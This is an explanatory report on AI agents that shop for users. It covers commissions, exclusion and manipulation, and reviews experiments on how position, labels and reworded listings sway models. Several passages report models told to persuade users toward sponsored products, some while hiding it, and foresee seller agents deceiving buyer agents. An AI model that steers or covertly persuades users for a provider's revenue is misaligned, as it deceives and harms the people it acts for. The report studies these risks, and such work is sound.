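# AI Agents That Search, Compare and Buy for Their Users: Influence and Accountability

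## The parties and steps in a purchase delegated to an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out the steps needed to reach a goal it is given, including actions on outside websites and services. Shopping is one of the uses that AI companies advertise most. A person describes what they want, and the agent searches for it, compares the options and can also place the order and pay. A personal AI agent is one that a company offers to an individual to act for them across many services. The same agent may buy someone's train ticket and answer their email.

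Search engines and chatbots return information or a recommendation, but the person still has to choose, fill in the forms and chase the delivery. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law in the UK, described the shift to AI agents in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) as a move from using tools to "delegating outcomes". A monthly repeat order also saves effort, but it follows rules fixed in advance, whereas an agent works out its own steps and changes them when something goes wrong. In a delegated purchase, software does much of the searching and sometimes decides what to buy, and the company that supplies the software stands between the shopper and the shop.

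### From the request to the return

Maya, an invented shopper, asks an agent for a quiet washing machine under £450. The agent must first turn her request into search criteria. The price limit is easy to apply, but "quiet" is harder to interpret. Manufacturers publish noise ratings for the spin cycle, whereas Maya may care more about the hum of the wash cycle at night, and she has not said how much extra she would pay for a quieter machine. The agent can ask her, guess, or use what it has stored from earlier conversations. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), lists such memory as one of three capabilities of AI agents, alongside planning and using other software. The CMA uses the DRCF to coordinate with the UK's financial regulator, its communications regulator and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection.

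Next the agent retrieves a candidate set, meaning the options it considers before it chooses. It may query a search engine, open retailers' pages in a browser or send requests straight to a shop's database. Three machines on the market fit Maya's request:

| Offer | Price | Worth to Maya | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £380 | £460 | None |
| B | £430 | £480 | Pays the agent provider a 10% commission |
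| C | £370 | £470 | The retailer blocks AI agents |

"Worth" here is the most Maya would pay for that machine if she knew everything relevant about it. The agent can only estimate this amount from what it knows about her.

The agent then compares the machines. The DRCF sees a possible saving for consumers here, because an agent could turn a plain-language request into a structured comparison across retailers, with fees included in the price. Unless the agent shows Maya how it made the comparison, she learns only which machine came first and perhaps a reason.

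The agent may now report a shortlist and stop, put one machine in a basket and wait for approval, or buy outright. An approval point is a moment when the agent must stop and get the user's consent. In a March 2026 survey of the field, the CMA described early shopping agents that could search, compare and start simple actions with the user's confirmation. Without a pause, an agent can compare, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which the DRCF warns users may struggle to follow.

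Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) describes two ways that agents pay, using data from merchants whose orders the company screens for fraud. Some shops support a commerce protocol, a shared technical format that lets the agent handle the checkout. At other shops, the agent uses the ordinary web pages as a shopper would, adding the item to the cart and typing in the address and payment details.

The agent doesn't need Maya's real card number on either route. LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* describes tokenisation, in which a substitute credential stands in for the live card. It also describes the Agent Payments Protocol, which adds "mandates", digitally signed statements of what the agent may do. Others can check these mandates, and the user can revoke them. There are three types: intent, cart and payment. In Maya's case, an intent mandate could record that the agent may look for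 a quiet machine under £450, a cart mandate the exact machine and price, and a payment mandate the charge that goes to the card network.

If a washing machine arrives dented or turns out louder than its rating, somebody has to open a claim, meet the deadline and show what the buyer agreed to. An agent can fill in the forms and keep the record. The seller may also use an agent to handle the claim, since the CMA lists refunds among the tasks that businesses already give to agents.

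### Who takes part

Maya is the user. In agency law and economics she is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent provider is the company that offers her the agent. The model developer trains the AI model that the agent runs on, and the provider may license that model or build its own. The platform is the marketplace, search engine or booking site where options appear and transactions take place. The merchant sells the machine, and the payment provider (a bank, a card network or a processor such as Stripe) moves the money. Any organisation that uses an agent is a deployer, so a shop whose own agent answers customers is both a merchant and a deployer.

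One company often fills several of these roles. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, is both provider and model developer for Muse, its personal AI agent, announced in *Introducing Muse* (2026). Maya might pay such a provider nothing. Muse, for example, is free for most of what people need, and Meta sells subscriptions to those who want more. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Meta hopes to offset the running costs with transaction fees from the purchases its agents make.

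Banks, merchants and payment networks have formal rules for charge-backs and fraud, but Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, told LaMontagne that there was still "a lot of negotiating" over whether and how those rules should apply to AI agents.

### The principal-agent problem

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party delegates a task to another, the two want different things, and the first cannot fully observe what the second does or knows. For example, a person selling a house wants the best price, but the estate agent, who earns a small percentage of it, gains little from another month of viewings and may advise taking the first decent offer. The seller sees that offer but not the ones that more effort would have brought in. The seller also cannot fully observe how hard the agent tried (hidden action) or what the agent knew about the market (hidden information).

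As remedies, principals can monitor the agent, tie its pay to the result, or switch to another agent. Each remedy has drawbacks, and monitoring takes up the time they hoped to save.

An AI agent has no income of its own, so the interests that may diverge from Maya's are those of its provider, which shapes how the software ranks options and collects any revenue the ranking brings in. The provider in turn delegates to a model that may not behave as the provider intended. The CMA distinguishes these two risks. One is that the agent is not a "faithful servant", because somebody has steered it towards options that suit the user less well. The other is error, such as a fabricated fact about a product, and the CMA notes that faithful agents make errors too. Maya would find it hard to tell which had occurred, since either can lead the agent to buy the wrong machine.

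### Whose agent it is

The relationship between provider and user depends on where the agent comes from. LaMontagne describes three types. Two come from *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper on markets with AI agents by a research group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, and the third from current practice.

A merchant or platform can build its own agent. The paper calls this a "bowling-shoe" agent, because the customer uses it on the premises and never owns it. It is easy to use and works well in the one environment the shop made it for. In LaMontagne's example, a customer asks Walmart's agent to plan a unicorn-themed birthday party for eight children, and the agent could gather items from the party, bakery and toy departments. It would have no particular reason to consider other shops' products.

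An independent provider, usually an AI company, can offer an agent that shops across many retailers. This type currently leads the market. Agents from four companies (Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Google) placed 94% of the agent orders that Forter counted in the last week of November 2026. These providers are independent of the shops but could still accept payments from them or from advertisers, and Hedges expects the economics of advertising to tempt them.

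The user controls another kind of agent, which the paper calls "bring-your-own", setting it up around their own preferences and using it across platforms. Somebody has to configure and manage this agent, some retailers' systems may not accept it, and it is not settled who will pay for it. Start-ups and consumer groups, including Consumer Reports, are exploring ways to make it work.

The line between an independent provider's agent and a user-controlled one is not always clear. Meta has announced a version of Muse that encrypts a person's data and conversations with a key only that person holds. The user would control who reads the data, while Meta would still write the software that makes the choices. Who owns the agent matters a good deal for bias, but even a user-controlled agent usually runs on a model that someone else trained.

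### How much the agent does alone

Agents also differ in how much they do without asking the user. The DRCF sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy. The right-hand column below applies these levels to Maya's washing machine purchase.

| Level | What the system does | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Reacts to a single request, with no initiative, memory or outside action | Summarises reviews that she pastes in |
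| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools such as search and proposes next moves, which the user carries out | Gives her a shortlist with links |
| Operator | Handles a bounded task from start to finish once the user authorises it, copes with routine exceptions and reports back | Orders a machine within her limits and tells her the delivery date |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates longer work without constant prompts, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions | Works out from repair bills that the old machine is failing, finds a replacement and asks before paying |
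| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help, perhaps under a budget limit or a kill switch | Runs the household budget and replaces the machine unasked |

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and called the top two levels still largely theoretical. That judgement already looks dated. Meta says that Muse, released six months later, makes suggestions unprompted, advances a person's goals on its own after they close the app, and asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. That description is close to the DRCF's collaborator level. But Muse works as an assistant when someone asks it only for a shortlist, so the level depends on the task and the permissions as much as on the software. The scale also doesn't measure whose interests the software serves, and even software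 at the assistant level can put the wrong item at the top of a shortlist.

### Products and their use in late 2026

Muse, Meta's mass-market agent, runs on a dedicated virtual computer in Meta's cloud and has its own browser, which it can use to open shops, fill out forms and negotiate for a person. According to Meta, a second agent called Sentinel, on the same machine but isolated from Muse, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which generates a one-time card. Link also covers lost or damaged goods and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. Users can inspect an audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, reported on 9 November that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026)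 confirmed its arrival in Britain on 24 November.

Published figures on how many people buy this way are easy to misread because they count different things. The broadest count includes anyone who used AI at any point while shopping. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), which carries a release from the software company Salesforce, reports that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, and that brands with their own AI shopper agents grew sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. Salesforce sells such agents, and the retailers that buy them probably differ from the rest in other ways too. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* reported a Salesforce survey of 501 Australian consumers in which 37% had tried a personal AI agent, though they may not have let it pay for anything.

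A narrower measure counts only people who click through to a shop from an AI service. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that such traffic to US retail sites rose 91% from a year earlier. These visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, compared with 17% more often the year before. These shoppers make their purchases themselves, and many may have made up their minds before they arrive.

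Orders that an agent placed itself are far rarer but growing fast. Forter recorded 197 times as many over Cyber Week 2026 as in the 2025 peak season, when there were very few. Muse placed 53% of them in the week to 29 November, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. The average agent-placed order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Agents used shops' own pages for 15% of their orders in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November, a change that seems to have come from Muse's arrival.

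Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report that Landymore cites. That is equal to about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same shopping days in 2025. At Forter's average order value, $20 million comes to roughly 92,000 orders, or fewer than one for every hundred Muse users even if Muse had placed them all. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and said that the consumers who use it seem to be coming back.

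## Where influence enters a delegated choice

An influence on a choice is anything that makes the chooser, whether a person or a piece of software, more likely to pick one option than another. A friend's honest advice, a discount and a lie are all influences, so the word doesn't imply wrongdoing. Information, persuasion, manipulation and steering are narrower terms that are harder to separate than they seem.

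Information is a true statement that helps someone judge an option, such as the noise rating of a washing machine. The way it is worded can also affect what they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Both statements report the same fact, so a surgeon who deliberately picks one of them informs the patient but also pushes them slightly toward one choice.

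Persuading someone means offering reasons they can weigh and reject. A salesman persuades when he argues that a longer guarantee justifies a higher price. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets are a borderline case. They work on fear, and smokers may learn nothing new from them, but it isn't obvious that the warnings manipulate anyone.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some define it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, often by staying hidden, others as trickery, and others as pressure that falls short of coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) takes the hidden-influence view. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting weaknesses in how that person decides. This definition fits an advert timed for the hour when someone is tired and lonely,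 but it fits nagging less well because people notice when they are being nagged. In all the shopping cases, the influence works through a mistake or a weakness and gives the buyer no good reason for the choice.

An algorithm that tests thousands of page layouts and keeps whichever sells most is harder to classify. It may select a layout that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen it, although nobody intended that result. One answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. That answer seems right for AI agents too, because a company can train a model to increase sales without telling it to deceive.

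Steering means moving a choice towards an option for reasons other than the user's interest. Because the definition depends on motive, a company can steer openly and with true statements. A cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level to improve customers' health influences them without steering them. If salad is also the most profitable dish, even the manager may not know which reason decided where it went. The same doubt arises whenever an agent recommends a product that both suits the user and pays a commission.

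### How platforms influence a person at a screen

A marketplace or booking site controls the order of its results, and a shopper who reads only the first few never considers the rest. The site sells some of the best positions as advertisements and chooses the defaults, such as the delivery option that applies unless the shopper changes it. It may also use misleading design, often called dark patterns. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) gives scarcity timers, forced-confirmation dialogs and deceptively placed buttons as examples. The CMA has acted against false claims of urgency.

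Someone shopping on a screen can defend herself against adverts by scrolling past sponsored results or installing an ad blocker. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that many people still struggle to tell which results are adverts. But the adverts and the ordinary results are at least separate items on the page, and anyone who distrusts the ranking can look further down.

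### Five points of entry

In *Algorithmic Consumers*, Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) gave that name to software that predicts what a person needs, picks a product, and negotiates and completes the purchase. One of their examples was a Samsung washing machine that could order its own detergent and notify the owner by phone afterwards. They divided the process into data collection, analysis, decision and implementation. Today's agents also explain their choices in fluent prose, which is another point where influence can enter.

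| Point of entry | Who can exert influence | On whom | Could Maya notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting the request | The agent provider, through questions and stored preferences; advertisers, before she asks | Maya | She sees the questions, but not the ones the agent skipped |
| Forming the candidate set | Retailers and platforms that admit or block agents; merchants that write descriptions; the provider, which picks the sources | The agent | Hardly ever, since a missing product leaves no trace |
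| Scoring the options | The provider, through the weights; merchants and platforms, through what the agent reads | The agent | Only if she sees the scores or repeats the search elsewhere |
| Presenting the result | The provider | Maya | She sees the words but may not recognise promotion |
| Carrying out the purchase | The merchant, the platform and the payment provider | The agent, and Maya if it asks her to approve | Yes, if she checks the basket or the receipt |

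**Eliciting the request.** Maya asked for a quiet machine. If the agent replies by asking which brands she trusts, it biases the search towards well-known manufacturers before any comparison begins. The agent may instead infer her tastes from past purchases, which Gal and Elkin-Koren warn tends to perpetuate old choices. They also expected targeted advertising to survive as a way of changing the preferences that people state to their software. For example, an advert could persuade Maya to request a particular brand before the agent starts searching.

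Users can also exert influence here. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding an instruction of thirty tokens, or roughly twenty words, to the user's request removed the sponsorship effect in every model, except when the sponsored products were themselves harmful. The instruction is easy to add, but it only helps users who already suspect that sponsorship could affect the recommendations.

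**Forming the candidate set.** An agent often begins by choosing among tools, which are outside services it can call, such as a retailer's product search. The company behind each tool writes its description. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) measured how these descriptions affect which tools models select, and warned that companies could tune them to capture traffic from agents. If an agent selects one retailer's tool over a rival's, it may consider that retailer's whole stock and never see the rival's.

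Exclusion also influences a choice without changing anybody's mind. Philosophers of manipulation distinguish between altering a person's attitudes and altering the options in front of them, and some would call only the first manipulation. The retailer that sells machine C blocks AI agents, perhaps because it wants shoppers to visit its own pages. It has changed what Maya is likely to buy without tricking her or trying to sell her machine B, and she can't object to losing an option she never knew existed.

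When an agent scores the options, its provider has decided, directly or through training, how much price, quality and the provider's own revenue count. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a monopoly AI platform that sells both subscriptions and advertising, describes how a sponsored comparison may favour a product that fits the user less well. A more capable AI model doesn't remove the provider's incentive to count revenue. It understands the user's requirements better, which makes its recommendations more useful and also improves the information available for matching adverts. But users also lose more when sponsorship distorts better recommendations, so the provider has to weigh the improved ad matching against that greater loss.

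**Presenting the result.** A list of ten hotels can carry a "sponsored" tag beside one of them, but when a model compresses the list into a sentence of advice, Liu observes, "that tag has nowhere to attach". Liu tested the effect of such advice by simulating a travel booking site that earned commission. One model wrote messages to sell the site's trips, and another, playing the traveller, read either those messages or a bare factual description of the same trip. A fixed rule then turned the traveller model's impressions into a yes or no. Across 143 pairs, the sales messages produced 7.7 more acceptances per hundred than the factual descriptions with one traveller model and 3.5 more with another, although the smaller effect was statistically significant only in a larger sample.

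No human traveller took part, and Liu chose offers where a small influence can reverse the answer. The bare description contained no sales language, so some of the gap may come from livelier writing in general rather than from a preference for the trips that paid most.

**Carrying out the purchase.** Even if Maya's agent chooses the right machine, it may also buy extras she doesn't want. A checkout page may add a warranty by default, or a merchant's agent may offer Maya's agent an upgrade. In *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, Bartholomew (2026) notes that Salesforce promotes agents that can "effortlessly upsell". In *Agentic AI systems and algorithmic accountability*, Kang (2025) expects a new "manipulation layer" in which sellers' agents use deceptive language or invented credentials to win a sale from buyers' agents. Maya is most likely to notice the influence at this stage, because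 the warranty appears on the bill, though she may already have paid by the time she sees it.

### How exclusion and commission compound each other

Maya's three machines show how influence at one point can depend on influence at another. Suppose that the agent gives each machine a score:

score = benefit to the user + w × commission

The benefit is what the machine is worth to Maya minus its price, which is £80 for A, £50 for B and £100 for C. Only B earns the agent provider a commission, 10% of £430, or £43. The weight w measures how much the provider's income counts in the choice. At w = 0 the agent ignores the commission, and at w = 1 a pound for the provider counts as much as a pound for Maya. A therefore scores 80, B scores 50 + 43w and C scores 100.

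If C is missing, B wins when 43w is greater than 30, or when w exceeds about 0.70. With C present, B has to make up a gap of 50, so w must exceed about 1.16.

| Weight on commission | Purchase with C available | Purchase with C blocked | Cost to Maya of blocking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | C, worth £100 to her after paying | A, worth £80 | £20 |
| w = 0.8 | C, worth £100 | B, worth £50 | £50 |
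| w = 1.2 | B, worth £50 | B, worth £50 | £0 |

At w = 0.8, B scores 84.4. The commission alone costs Maya nothing, because C still wins. Blocking alone costs her £20, because an unbiased agent then chooses A. Together they cost her £50, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. In the bottom row, the bias is strong enough to cost her £50 whether or not the retailer blocks the agent, so the zero there does not mean that she loses nothing.

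For any set of products, the weight at which a commissioned product wins equals the gap in benefit between it and the best rival the agent can see, divided by the commission. Each good rival that drops out narrows the gap. A tester who gives this agent all three machines at w = 0.8 will see it buy C and may conclude that the commission has no effect. The bias shows only when C is missing, as it is from the shops Maya's agent can reach.

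If the seller of A also paid a 10% commission, or £38, most of B's advantage would cancel out, and w would have to exceed 6 before B won. At w = 0.8, the seller of A could win back the order with a commission of just over £5.50, and the seller of B could then raise its own. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models this kind of contest for advisers in financial products and health services. Ottaviani explains in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* that the difference between rival commissions determines a broker's advice, and that the result is "a race to the top". Commissions can also lower the fee that the buyer pays the broker, which is relevant to agents that are free to use, although the sellers still have to recover the money.

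The calculation holds prices and quality fixed, but real sellers change both. *A model of biased intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) shows that an intermediary's bias can leave consumers better off when the interests of sellers and buyers are congruent, because the favoured firm then has an incentive to offer a better deal than its rival. When those interests conflict, the favoured firm offers a worse deal and the bias harms consumers. B looks like a case of conflict, because it is the most expensive of the three machines, it gives Maya the least for her money, and its seller has to pay the provider £43 from every sale. Whether a provider may take such a commission at all is a question about loyalty.

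### The argument that delegation protects people

Gal and Elkin-Koren set out an early version of the hopeful view of these agents. Software can compare far more offers than a person has time for and read contract terms that most buyers skip. It can ignore the colour of the packaging, and it won't buy chocolate at the till on impulse. Gal and Elkin-Koren expected sellers to respond by spending less on exploiting such biases and more on quality information that algorithms can read, which might help even shoppers who don't use an agent.

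Stated in full, the argument that delegation frees people from manipulation has four premises:

1. Manipulative selling exploits human weaknesses such as impulse and fatigue.
2. Software has no such weaknesses.
3. When an agent makes the choice, sellers' influence no longer reaches the user.
4. The agent pursues only the user's interest.

Each premise of the argument is partly true, but Gal and Elkin-Koren did not accept all of it. They acknowledged that tricks a human would avoid might work on algorithms, and they predicted a technological race in which suppliers would look for the algorithms' blind spots. They also said that their list of benefits assumed an algorithm that served only the consumer's interests.

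Many sales techniques, such as countdown clocks, exploit human weakness. But a false noise rating misleads anyone who relies on it, however calm they are, and blocking machine C doesn't exploit anyone's weakness either. An agent may be better placed than Maya to catch the false rating, since it can check the rating against hundreds of reviews, but it needs honest reviews to do so.

Software has weaknesses of its own, even though it doesn't crave chocolate. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that shopping agents respond to a product's position on the page, to platforms' tags and to reworded descriptions, and that telling them to ignore position does not remove the bias. A seller who exploits such a weakness can get Maya's agent to choose the machine the seller wants her to have, without ever communicating with her.

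Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who brings him to the hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him anyway. He has tricked the officer and manoeuvred the psychiatrist. A merchant who fools Maya's agent likewise manoeuvres Maya. She may hold no false beliefs about washing machines, but she is bound by her decision to let the agent buy.

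### The user still reads what the agent reports

Any agent that recommends products before it buys can still influence its user. To test how far a model's recommendations can move people, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly marked a fifth of the titles, chosen at random, as sponsored. Participants either used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher or talked to one of five leading AI models.

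| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chat that showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chat in which the model tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat in which the model tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%. The instruction to persuade caused the difference, since moving from the search page to a neutral chat had no significant effect. With labels, the rate fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was within the range of chance. Only 22% of people reported noticing any bias when the model tried to persuade them openly, and 15% did when it hid the attempt.

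The models praised sponsored books almost every time, but praise did not predict who would choose one. The strongest predictors were caveats about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics experimentally, so the link may not be causal. An agent could use the same tactics with Maya by writing two warm paragraphs about machine B and calling machine A a decent budget option that some owners find noisy. Every word might be true, so she would have nothing to correct, and she would have no list of results where she could notice what the agent had played down.

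The experiment measured influence more clearly than harm. The researchers drew their catalogue from lists of readers' favourite books and chose the sponsored titles at random, so a steered reader still received a well-liked book. Participants in every group were about equally willing to keep their choice when offered a dollar instead. In the three groups where the model tried to persuade, the share of all participants who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points once they learned which books were sponsored. People may take more care over an expensive purchase, such as a washing machine, than over a cheap e-book. The models were following explicit orders to promote, so the 61% measures what a provider could do, not how often providers do it.

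### When the agent has more than one interest to serve

The remaining premise, that the agent pursues only the user's interest, means that w is zero. Some agents may meet that condition, but a merchant has little reason to build one that does. Bartholomew argues that companies build shopping agents to influence customers as well as assist them. He cites Mastercard's report that its shopping assistant turns 15% to 20% more browsers into buyers than traditional search does. That increase could reflect better matching, harder selling or both. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, which Bartholomew wrote with law professor Samuel Becher, adds that a biased algorithm may be much harder to detect and contest than a biased salesperson.

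Defenders of delegation can reply that Maya keeps her freedom at a higher level, because she chooses the agent and can replace it. Gal and Elkin-Koren take this seriously but doubt that users could judge how well an agent serves them. They compare such software to a car repair, whose quality the customer may be unable to assess even afterwards. They expect most users to accept the software's choices without checking, as they do with online contracts. The CMA also worries, in *Agentic AI and consumers*, that people who delegate for a long time become less able to spot a poor choice. Gal (2018), in *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice*, sees a conflict between satisfying today's preferences efficiently and keeping the ability to form new ones. Losing that ability would matter more when buying books and gifts than when buying washing machines.

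An agent that takes no commission, sees most of the market and reports its comparison plainly would still protect Maya from countdown clocks, clever packaging and some of the small print. That could help a tired, hurried or easily pressed shopper a great deal, even if the agent has quirks of its own. But many users share the same agent, so a trick that exploits its quirks could affect all of them, whereas sales tricks aimed at people work on only some. Kang therefore expects the danger to shift from misleading individual consumers to manipulating millions of agents at once. Muse placed more than half of the agent orders that Forter counted in the last week of November 2026, so a seller who learned how to influence Muse could reach most of the market.

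## Experiments on what sways AI agents when they choose

Researchers can find out what an agent responds to by offering it the same products many times and changing the details at random. Real marketplaces rarely allow that, so most experiments use simulated shops, where no money changes hands and the researchers control every listing.

### Position, labels, price and ratings

Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They copied listings from Amazon in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, and told each model to buy a good product for a typical person with no particular requirements. For each category, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, star ratings and review counts. They also assigned three labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the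 shop's own endorsement) and a notice that only a few were left. Because the labels were assigned at random, any difference in how often a model bought products with a given label must come from the label.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices. The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choices among several options. It gives each product j a score U(j), which adds up the effects of its features, and sets the chance that the agent buys it at

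P(j) = exp(U(j)) ÷ [exp(U(1)) + … + exp(U(8))]

A feature that adds b to the score therefore multiplies the product's odds by exp(b). With Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. A product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. With the label, its odds are 2.9 to 9, or a 24% chance. The table applies the same calculation to the other features.

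| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains the "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains 0.1 of a star | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Has twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Costs 10% less | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gains the "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Gains the "only a few left" notice | 9% | 9% | 7% |

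All three models favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. But a place in the top row helped a product more than a 10% price cut did. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a product that moved up a row could be priced roughly twice as high and still sell as often. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

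Sellers buy advertisements partly to get a better place on the page, and this can outweigh the penalty for the "Sponsored" label. If an advert moves a product from the bottom row to the top, the combined effect of the label and the move raises a 10% chance of being chosen to 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The position bias persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of product data, so it doesn't come from how the models see a page. Telling the models to ignore position and put price first made them three to six times as sensitive to price and weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained.

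Explicit limits worked much better. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never broke a stated limit on budget, colour or brand, and Claude Sonnet 4 broke only the colour limit, in about 4% of trials. Such an agent would probably keep to Maya's £450 limit, but position and labels would affect which machine it chose within that limit.

The models also sometimes failed to choose a clearly better listing. In one test, all eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less, and GPT-4.1 still chose a more expensive one 9% of the time. When one listing was rated 0.1 of a star higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 passed it over in 29% of trials. According to their own explanations, the models sometimes missed the difference and sometimes dismissed a lower price as a pricing error.

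To measure how concentrated purchases are, Allouah and colleagues ran each product category 1,000 times per model, shuffling only the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Two of the eight staplers, from Amazon Basics and Arrow, never sold. Real purchases would probably be more varied, because every simulated buyer made the same vague request and real users ask for different things. But a person with no strong preference about staplers might well make a similarly vague request.

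### What a sentence in a listing is worth

Sellers often can't choose their place in the ranking, but they write their own descriptions. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its listing, using the rivals' listings and sales figures. The instructions allowed it to rearrange true facts but not to invent features. When the researchers reran the test on the same 200 shuffled pages with the new text, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

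Those averages combine the three quarters of category and model pairings in which the rewrite had no detectable effect with the rest, in which it added between 9 and 24 points. One desk mat gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title put its size and its non-slip, waterproof surface near the front. The same title added 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the latter gain could be due to chance. Only one seller at a time used a rewrite, so the experiment did not test whether the gains would last if every seller did the same.

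Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, put a price on such wording. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. The results for headphones include these:

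| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | None (avoided) | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

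With GPT-4o, the seller of a $130 pair of headphones could charge about $17 more by adding the best-seller claim. Whether that is a bias depends on the claim. If 10,000 people really bought the headphones, an agent may reasonably give the claim some weight as evidence. GPT-4o's preference in the last row is harder to defend, because it would pay 22% more for the cheerful version even though both listings state the same fact. The expert's relevance also mattered, since "Recommended by audio experts" was worth about 2% on a coffee machine and a recommendation from a suitable expert was worth almost 22%.

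An experiment that reports only how often a model chooses the product with a given phrase can make a trivial influence look powerful. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the best-seller claim every time, but it also chose a product with a bland factual sentence almost every time. The bland sentence lost its advantage when the product cost about 2% more. The premium at which a phrase loses its advantage is a better indication of its influence, but it also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the gap was 10%, so a large premium from that model may mean only that it is insensitive to price.

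*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a more realistic web shop. It found large, predictable shifts in the agents' choices there too, even though the agents don't have the mental limits that help explain such biases in people.

### Agents that deal with other agents

A merchant's agent can answer questions and make offers, which gives it more ways to influence a buyer than a fixed listing has. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market that Microsoft built to study this. Agents for customers search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 invented restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and the customer's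 gain from an order is

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. An order from a restaurant without the outdoor seating is thus a complete waste of money.

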